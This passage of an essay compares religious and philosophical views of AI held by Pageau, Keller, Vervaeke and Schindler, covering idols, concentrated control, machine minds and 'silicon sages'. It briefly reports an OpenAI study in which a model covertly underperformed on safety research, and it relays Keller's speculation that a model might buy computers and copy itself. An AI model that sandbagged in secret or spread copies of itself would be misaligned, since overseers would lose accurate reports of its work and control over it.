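The picture of a secret person in control also seems to clash with Pageau's claim that nobody can control the race to build AI. Revelation suggests how both could be true, because the beast that people worship itself serves the dragon. Similarly, a company could decide what its chatbot tells millions of people and still be unable to leave the race. The people at the top would then seem less like tyrants and more like servants of Mammon.

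The second picture is the heavenly Jerusalem, which closes Revelation. The city comes down from heaven with a garden at its centre, and the kings of the earth bring their glory into it. Pageau takes it as an image of technology in its proper place, with the natural in the middle and the artificial serving it. It also matters to him that the city descends, as he thinks the unity of anything does, whereas the people of Shinar built upwards from bricks.

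The Pope's Jerusalem is the city of Nehemiah, where each family repaired its own section of the wall. People can copy that example, for instance by making many groups each responsible for part of the work. Pageau's is the heavenly Jerusalem, which nobody can build because it is a gift. He can say what a good technological society would look like, but he gives much less advice about how to get there.

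Keller liked the city and called it a future worth working for. He found the beast "inherently dull". He expects greater intelligence to produce more variety rather than one shiny thing telling everybody what to do.

### Making a god for yourself

Pageau also sees idols outside Revelation, in things as ordinary as writing. *Technological Cannibalism*, his 2023 conversation with Jacob Howland on The Symbolic World, begins with Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates tells of an Egyptian god who offers writing to a king as an aid to memory. The king objects that people will stop remembering for themselves. Pageau added that a written text cannot answer questions as a speaker can. He said writing is a means that can become "something of an idol" when it loses its connection to its purpose.

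Pageau compared technology to the garments of skin that God makes for Adam and Eve when they leave Eden. The skins protect them in a hostile world, but they come from dead animals. Pageau's ancestors could make fire with a bow and string. He only has to flick a lighter, which makes him far more powerful than they were, but he would probably freeze if he lost it in a Quebec forest.

Howland observed that the God of the Bible feeds people, while pagan gods tend to feed on them. Pageau thought AI was doing something similar by "farming intelligence from humans", including the badly paid workers who mark a machine's output as good or bad and everyone who has ever picked out traffic lights to get into a website. He also predicted that ChatGPT would begin to decline once it trained on its own output. That has not happened so far, and AI models have improved enormously since then, but his point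 about the workers doesn't depend on the prediction.

At the 2024 panel, Pageau listed "the idol problem" among his main worries about AI. People make something, decide that it is greater than they are, and submit to it, without noticing that they are also submitting to whoever runs it. He gave the example of a survey that the Quebec government had emailed to his daughter and other students, but not to their parents. It asked whether they would be willing to tell their problems to an AI counsellor, which would supposedly be free of human prejudice.

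The survey result falls far short of worship, and there is a decent case for an AI counsellor if a child would otherwise wait months to see anyone. The example is useful for its claim about prejudice. A child who believes the machine has no opinions will take its advice as simply true, instead of allowing for bias as they could with a counsellor whose opinions they knew about. Yet somebody chose what the machine learned from and how it should answer. Vervaeke took the worry seriously and said that cults were already forming around AI.

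Polonetsky and Tene add a further danger from Psalm 115. The psalmist mocks idols that have mouths but cannot speak, and warns that people who make and trust them become like them. Schindler had a similar fear, that people would gradually adapt their habits to a heartless kind of intelligence. This danger would remain even if the machine had no secret master.

### Who holds the keys

Pageau told Keller that he sees AI as an extension of human power, and that a few people already "hold the keys". He said that Google could direct his attention towards its own ideological ends by deciding what he finds. Companies could also train AI to detect hate speech and act on it at once, and he saw this spreading from social media into payment systems, with people losing their bank accounts. He did not mention Revelation 13, but it ends by describing a similar exclusion, in which nobody can buy or sell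 without the mark of the beast.

Peterson answered that this was nothing new, since every increase in ability has also made tyrants more capable. Keller replied that only large organisations once had computers, until the personal computer made them available to everybody. He expected AI to become so cheap that people would soon have their own AIs, which would remove advertisements and compare fifteen versions of a news story to show how each was slanted.

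Pageau replied that more power always brings more decentralisation and more control "at the same time". In *1984*, officials have to rewrite old newspapers, whereas someone can now alter an online record with a click. Keller said that a thousand other copies would survive. But some of Keller's own examples supported Pageau's point. Amazon let any small shop reach the whole world, and then began to control the flow of information. Apple's App Store opened a market to programmers, but Apple takes 30% of the proceeds.

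Pageau's rejoinder, as he worded it, is hard to refute because almost any outcome contains some of both. Separating the use of AI from the building of it makes the rejoinder more informative. Use has spread about as widely as Keller expected, but Polonetsky and Tene wrote in July 2026 that "two governments, a half-dozen companies and a handful of individuals" hold most of the computing power, money and talent for building it. Keller's personal assistant would protect its owner only if the owner, and not the company that trained it, decided what to filter out.

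Even if Keller were right about all this, he would have answered only the worry about keys. Pageau thinks people have come to worship their own desires. A private AI that did whatever its owner wanted would serve that worship perfectly, so breaking up the big companies would not help.

Peterson's answer to this deeper problem was that the combined ethical choices of individuals will determine whether AI leads to Jerusalem or the beast. Keller gave an example: engineers who believe in what they are making will build good things, while those who are just tuning an algorithm to get more clicks may make "something beastly". But good individual choices don't always produce a good result overall. In the race described earlier, a company that slows down on principle may lose to one that doesn't.

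Keller added that societies can change the rules. They have restricted alcohol at times, and they could decide that advertising should not fund technology platforms. He recalled how Americans built suburbs after the Second World War, found that this had cut people off from one another, and started designing towns differently. Peterson pointed out that Americans had twenty years to learn this, and that they would not have as long with AI.

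Pageau ended the conversation more gloomily than Keller, but with some hope. He thought the image of the beast was the more likely of the two to appear soon, and said that the use of technology during the Covid pandemic, especially in Canada, had made him much more worried. In his view, people were rushing towards AI like lemmings and needed to put their desires in order first. Yet he believes truth wins and the story has a happy ending, although "we might have to go through hell before we get there".

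Pageau and Keller share that hope for different reasons. Keller is hopeful because people have adjusted to dangerous inventions before, including the atomic bomb, so a disaster with AI would count against his reasoning. Pageau's hope comes from the last chapters of Revelation, where the heavenly city arrives only after the catastrophes.

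## Whether machines can have minds of their own or become wise

Early in their 2022 conversation, Pageau and Keller disagreed about whether AI will always depend on humans, as the image in Revelation talks only because somebody else gives it breath. Keller explained that a language model can summarise a long book, and Pageau asked why a computer would care to get the gist of a story. In the transcript from The Singju Post, Pageau says that AI "doesn't exist independently from humans" and has no care of its own.

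### Where the caring comes from

Keller explained that people ask Google hundreds of millions of questions a day and rate the results, and that developers can train a model on those ratings. Pageau took this as evidence that the intelligence still comes from people, because they supply the "care", the judgement that one result is good and another bad. At the 2024 panel he went further and said that anything people make is "a derivation of their own consciousness". He thought AI could therefore only increase some people's power or live as a parasite on human minds.

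Keller answered with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. He said its makers first trained it on a large database of human games. They also had two copies play each other, starting with random moves, and trained the program on whichever moves won. The copies played horribly at first but ended up better than any human. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Pageau replied that the copies were still experimenting "towards the process of winning the game", and people had decided what counted as winning.

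Keller also argued that a model can learn about trees, dogs and running from images alone. Peterson objected that people choose what to photograph, so any collection of pictures reflects human interests. Keller agreed, but said that a picture also records far more about the physical world than the photographer noticed, which is why software can reconstruct a room in three dimensions from a flat photograph. He imagined an AI scientist that observes the sun in ultraviolet and radio waves for a month and discovers something new. This is a good answer to the claim that everything a machine knows comes from people, but it doesn't explain why the AI scientist would want to study the sun.

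Keller thought Pageau was wrong about people too. When Pageau said an infant is trying to survive, Keller answered that the connections between its neurons are trying only to reduce error, not to live. A baby watches things move, predicts what they will do next and corrects its mistakes, and an AI model does the same.

That may be true of the connections, but Pageau was talking about the baby. A baby that wanted only to avoid wrong predictions would do best in a dark, silent room, where nothing surprising happens. Philosophers call this the dark room problem. One reply is that hunger would be a very unwelcome surprise to a baby in that room, but this explanation relies largely on the baby's bodily needs. Peterson made a similar point when he said that people want things as well as expect them, and that their wants narrow what they pay attention to. Keller countered that somebody sitting idly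 on a beach can predict where a bird will fly without wanting anything from it, but Peterson said that this person would at least want the bird not to peck their eyes out.

Pageau then asked whether an AI could develop a goal that people would not understand. Keller said yes. A few mathematicians already pursue questions that mean nothing to 99.99% of people, and he could imagine an AI joining them and producing very novel ideas. He also thought that within ten years a model on an affordable computer could go on Amazon, buy a hundred more computers and copy itself. Pageau asked why it would do that, and Keller did not fully answer.

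### A result that few people expected

Keller was right about mathematics. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices, or tables of numbers, takes about *n*³ multiplications by the method students learn. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2, which would make multiplying two matrices take little more work than writing them down. Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof on 24 November 2026 that the exponent is 9/4. With that exponent, doubling the size of very large matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method students learn and 4 if the exponent were 2. OpenAI had already published the faster method in October, and the computer scientist Amir Shpilka soon explained it and gave an explicit algorithm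 in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026).

Neither Pageau nor Keller cited this result, which came years after their conversation. It counts against the idea that an AI system can only repeat what people already know, since a system that repeated the expert consensus would have answered 2. But people had posed the question more than fifty years earlier and had decided what counts as a proof, just as they had decided what counts as winning at Go. The result also provides no evidence that the system wanted to know the answer.

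Pageau can therefore keep his claim about care, but he has to give up any broader claim that people already possess whatever a machine can discover. Trained systems also don't always follow the aims people set for them. In "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks", OpenAI (November 2026) reported that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so. This doesn't show that the model has a purpose of its own either, since a system can depart from its instructions because of something it picked up in training.

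### Begotten and made

Schindler doubted that better performance could settle the matter. In the panel transcript on Petersonsphere, he said that people who ask whether machines are intelligent usually mean whether machines *behave* intelligently. For him, intelligence is a way of being before it is a way of acting. He cited the German philosopher Robert Spaemann for the principle that anything defined by its function becomes replaceable, because something else could perform the same function.

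Schindler then borrowed a phrase from the Christian creed, which calls Christ "begotten, not made". Living things beget other living things and pass on a unity they already have. A maker assembles separate parts, and Schindler did not know whether anything assembled in this way could be alive, or intelligent in his deeper sense. He was applying the idea of given unity from the car example to minds. He added that Aristotle saw growth and reproduction as forms of one power. In Schindler's example, a bird eats to keep itself going, and it breeds because its "birdness" also seeks to continue. So he thought the subject would become really interesting if one machine could beget another.

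Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist who hopes for wise machines, nevertheless agreed that there is no intelligence without life and that language models derive their sense of what matters from people. He called the models a "pantomime" of intelligence. But he saw no reason in principle why people could not create real intelligence, and he compared doing so to achieving flight.

For a long time only living things could fly. Then engineers worked out aerodynamics and built aeroplanes, and nobody says that an aeroplane merely simulates flying. Vervaeke said that if it did, he never really went to Dallas. Engineers also learned that separate parts can provide lift and propulsion in flight. Early inventors had copied birds and insects, whose wings do both.

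Schindler replied that flying is still an activity, and asked whether anyone could build a bird that experiences being one. Whether the comparison favours Vervaeke or Schindler depends on whether intelligence is something a creature does or something it is. But Vervaeke was not relying on performance alone. He thinks an intelligent system has to be autopoietic, meaning it continually makes and maintains itself. Such a system has needs, so some information is good or bad for it, and it has a reason to care. A real intelligence would have to do things for itself, but language models do everything for their users. He placed them between a table and a living thing because they organise themselves during training, but he thought they were nowhere near autopoietic. Some of his graduate students were working on chemical systems that sustain themselves and also solve problems.

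One of the panellists used to joke that he would take an AI seriously when he saw it poop. On Vervaeke's account this is a fairly good test, because an organism has to take in what it needs and get rid of what it doesn't.

Vervaeke worried that Schindler was relying on "crypto-vitalism", a belief in some secret ingredient of life. Schindler denied it, because in the classical philosophy he was drawing on, the form of a living thing is not a kind of matter at all. By the end he allowed that people might derive an artificial organism from a living one, in a sort of electronic cloning, and said that this would be frightening. The two were closer than they first sounded, since both thought that a mind needs life. They differed over whether people could build life from scratch.

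### What a machine would have to find relevant

Vervaeke's scientific work explains why he thinks caring is so important. He calls the central problem "relevance realization", meaning how a creature finds the few things that matter without first checking everything else. In *Meaning at Risk in the Age of Automated Information Processing*, he gives the example of hearing that today will be windy. Someone planning to sail and someone with a kite draw different conclusions, while someone staying in to watch films can ignore the wind. The sentence has the same logical implications for all of them, so they cannot use logic to work out which implications to think about.

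A few months after the panel, he co-wrote a paper with a stricter argument. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) holds that an algorithm operates in a "small world", where somebody has already defined the problem. Organisms, even bacteria, live in a "large world" and must first work out what the problem is. A bacterium can do this because it will die if it gets things wrong, so its goals are its own. Machines have only the purposes people give them, and the paper concludes that no algorithm can fully capture what the bacterium does.

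This is compatible with the flight argument, though it sounds like a reversal of it. Jaeger and colleagues use "machines" to mean physical devices that carry out algorithms. A self-making chemical system would not be a machine in that sense, so Vervaeke can hope for artificial minds and still believe that bigger language models will never become minds.

The matrix result tests this view less than it seems, because matrix multiplication is a very small world, with exact definitions and a clear standard of success. The system did have to find the useful steps in a proof search among a vast number of possible ones, which looks a lot like realising relevance. Engineers who use the theory itself pose the harder challenge to Jaeger and colleagues. *Realize What Matters* (2026) turns relevance realization into computational principles for organising very large amounts of text. If programs keep getting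 better at this, the part that no algorithm can capture may matter little in practice. A defender of the theory could still say that relevance depends on a task, and that a person has to supply the task.

### Vervaeke's plan for wise machines

Vervaeke set out his proposal in a spring 2023 video essay, *AI: The Coming Thresholds and The Path We Must Take*, soon after the release of GPT-4. The editor Sean Coyne thought it important but too academic and offered to turn it into something easier to read. The result was *Mentoring the Machines*, a book planned in four parts. Vervaeke and Coyne discussed it with the physicist Brian Keating on his channel Into the Impossible.

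The proposal rests on a difference between intelligence and rationality. An intelligent creature ignores almost everything, sometimes including what it needed to notice. Vervaeke uses "rationality" to mean the ability to catch this sort of self-deception, and only someone who cares about the truth will make the effort. He told the panel that intelligence accounts for perhaps 30% of the variation in rationality and even less of the variation in wisdom. Making a machine more intelligent therefore won't make it wise. He said that the language models of the time made things up and did not care that they did.

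He refused to predict what would happen next, and called the forecasts of utopia and of extinction within a year equally ridiculous. He talked instead about thresholds at which people will have to make decisions. They will have to decide whether to build machines that can truly correct themselves, which he thinks would require giving them bodies and needs. This would be very expensive, and companies may prefer machines that only imitate self-correction. If people do build self-correcting machines, he thinks they will need many of them, because, like the philosopher Hegel, he believes that minds acquire standards by recognising and correcting one another. The machines would then have a culture, and people would have to decide how to bring them up.

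Vervaeke rejects the obvious method of writing rules. Following the rule "be kind" means doing one thing with your child and another with your spouse, a student or a stranger. More rules could specify which applies when, but they would need rules too. At some point someone has to use judgement, which parents develop in their children by raising them to care about being kind. Vervaeke wants people to mentor machines in the same way. Notes on the essay in *an interesting video about implications* (2023) record the question he thinks people must be able to answer: "What would it be for these machines to flourish for themselves?"

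He thinks such machines should care about what is true, good and beautiful, and he would not try to make them serve human wishes. As he put it to the panel, people should "align them to God", which he meant in a non-theistic sense. Reality would still be far too complicated for them however powerful they became, and he hoped this would make them humble. He calls them "silicon sages" to make clear that he does not want them to be gods.

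Vervaeke saw three ways this could end. The machines might become enlightened and help people do the same. They might fail, in which case people would learn what is special about themselves. Or they might become enlightened and leave, as in the film *Her*. He thought this the least likely, because the enlightened people of history did not behave that way. Another panellist suggested that the machines might ask people to leave.

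The step from power to humility is the weakest in the plan. Plenty of powerful people have faced a world much bigger than themselves without becoming humble. Vervaeke would answer that these people were intelligent without being wise, but then the humility has to come from the mentoring, since facing a bigger world does not guarantee it.

### Sages nobody notices

Pageau's main objection to the idea of wise machines was that wisdom tends to be hidden. In the Gospels, Christ compares the kingdom of heaven to a seed and a pearl, small things that are easy to miss. Orthodox tradition speaks of people whose prayers hold up the world and whom nobody can identify. Pageau said that when a wise person becomes too visible, others find them annoying and want to kill them. AI systems have enormous reach and funding, which for him brought the probability of silicon sages "way down".

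Vervaeke replied that Pageau was imagining intelligence growing while everything else stayed the same. He argued that if machines could become vastly better than people at solving problems, they might also become vastly better at caring and being humble. He said that Socrates, Jesus and the Buddha adapted to whoever was in front of them rather than bulldozing them, and he asked Pageau to imagine that ability magnified.

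The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. Vervaeke could accept this for intelligence, since he says that cleverness does not bring wisdom. He would have to deny it for rationality, because he thinks nobody can be fully rational without caring about the good. But his argument does not rule out a machine that cares a great deal about the truth and very little about people.

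His examples also support Pageau's view, because Athens executed Socrates and the Romans crucified Jesus. A chatbot that questioned its users as Socrates questioned the Athenians might soon lose most of them. Keller was more optimistic about what people will tolerate. He thought a friend who always agreed with you would soon become boring, and Peterson mentioned research on marriage in which couples with more than eleven positive exchanges for every negative one were also heading for divorce. That is some reason to think there could be a market for a machine that disagrees now and then, but it is much weaker evidence of a market for one that questions people as Socrates did.

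Pageau also compared the builders of AI to the sorcerer's apprentice, who brings the brooms to life because he doesn't know why he shouldn't. The sorcerer would have left them alone. In Pageau's view, society is building these machines partly because it has been losing its traditions of wisdom.

Vervaeke agreed, and found some hope in it. Engineers have been able to copy intelligence because it is common. A child who has enough food, people to talk to and no serious trauma will develop it. Wisdom is much rarer, and he doubted that many of the engineers had it. To make wise machines, they would need wise people to learn from and an internet with more wisdom on it, so they would have to improve themselves first. But as Vervaeke admitted, a company that is content to build unwise machines can do so without any of this.

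The comparison with children bothered Pageau most. He thinks that what comes out of our nature is different from what we make, and that mythology everywhere keeps the two distinct. Vervaeke answered that people do make their children, biologically and culturally, and that everyone risked getting stuck on the word "making". He saw only two ways to get a self-correcting machine to behave well, programming and mentoring, and he expected programming to fail. He added that some of his students now surpass him, and that only a psychopath would mind.

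Vervaeke is right that upbringing is a kind of making, but his own theory gives Pageau a better reply than the one from mythology. A parent can teach a two-year-old to be kind because the child already wants food, comfort and approval. If language models care about nothing, as Vervaeke says, a mentor has no such wants to build on, so mentoring could only work on machines that do not exist yet.

### Whether language models have general intelligence

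At the panel, Vervaeke denied that the language models of the time had general intelligence. Psychologists since Charles Spearman have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Vervaeke said the models could score in the top tenth on a Harvard law exam but could not write a good philosophy essay for a sixteen-year-old's class. That assessment is now dated, and its reasoning had a gap even then. Spearman's finding is about how scores vary together across many people, so the fair comparison is across many models rather than between one model's strengths and weaknesses.

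Vervaeke has since shifted his emphasis to what language models lack, namely bodies, caring and the kind of knowledge that comes from taking part in a world. According to the description of his lecture *What AI Can Never Be* (Vervaeke, 2025), the models have "forms of generalized intelligence", although one chapter is titled "LLMs and the Illusion of Generalization". In the lecture, he also repeats his demand that people become wiser before they try to make wise machines.

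### What would change their minds

Pageau would have the most to explain if a system trained without human writing or human ratings took up a goal that nobody had given it and kept to it even when doing so harmed it. If he replied that people built the computer, he would have to rely on Schindler's distinction between begetting and making, because parents also produce their children and he does not conclude that children have no minds of their own. Schindler's doubts would be hard to maintain if somebody used lifeless materials to make a thing that fed itself, grew and had offspring.

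Keller predicts that a system able to buy computers and copy itself will appear around 2032. If AI systems far surpass people in most sciences by then but still start nothing unless someone asks them to, Pageau's view of them as an extension of people will look more plausible than Keller's.

Vervaeke's claim that rationality requires life is the easiest to refute, because ordinary commercial progress could produce a program that has no needs of its own but reliably catches its mistakes, even in messy situations where nobody has defined the problem. He has also said that if people try to build self-making minds and cannot, that would be fairly convincing evidence that living things have something special. Schindler found this the most illuminating part of his argument. But it would take many failures with very different designs, since inventors' long failure with flapping wings was little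 evidence that aeroplanes were impossible.

Wisdom is harder to test, because a model can learn to sound wise from books. It might be better to test the people who use it. Researchers could have one group consult a machine about difficult decisions for a year while another group manages without it, then take the machine away and compare how well both groups judge new cases. Vervaeke expects a good mentor's students to need the mentor less over time, so if the first group did worse, the machine would have been a poor mentor, even if all its advice had been sound.
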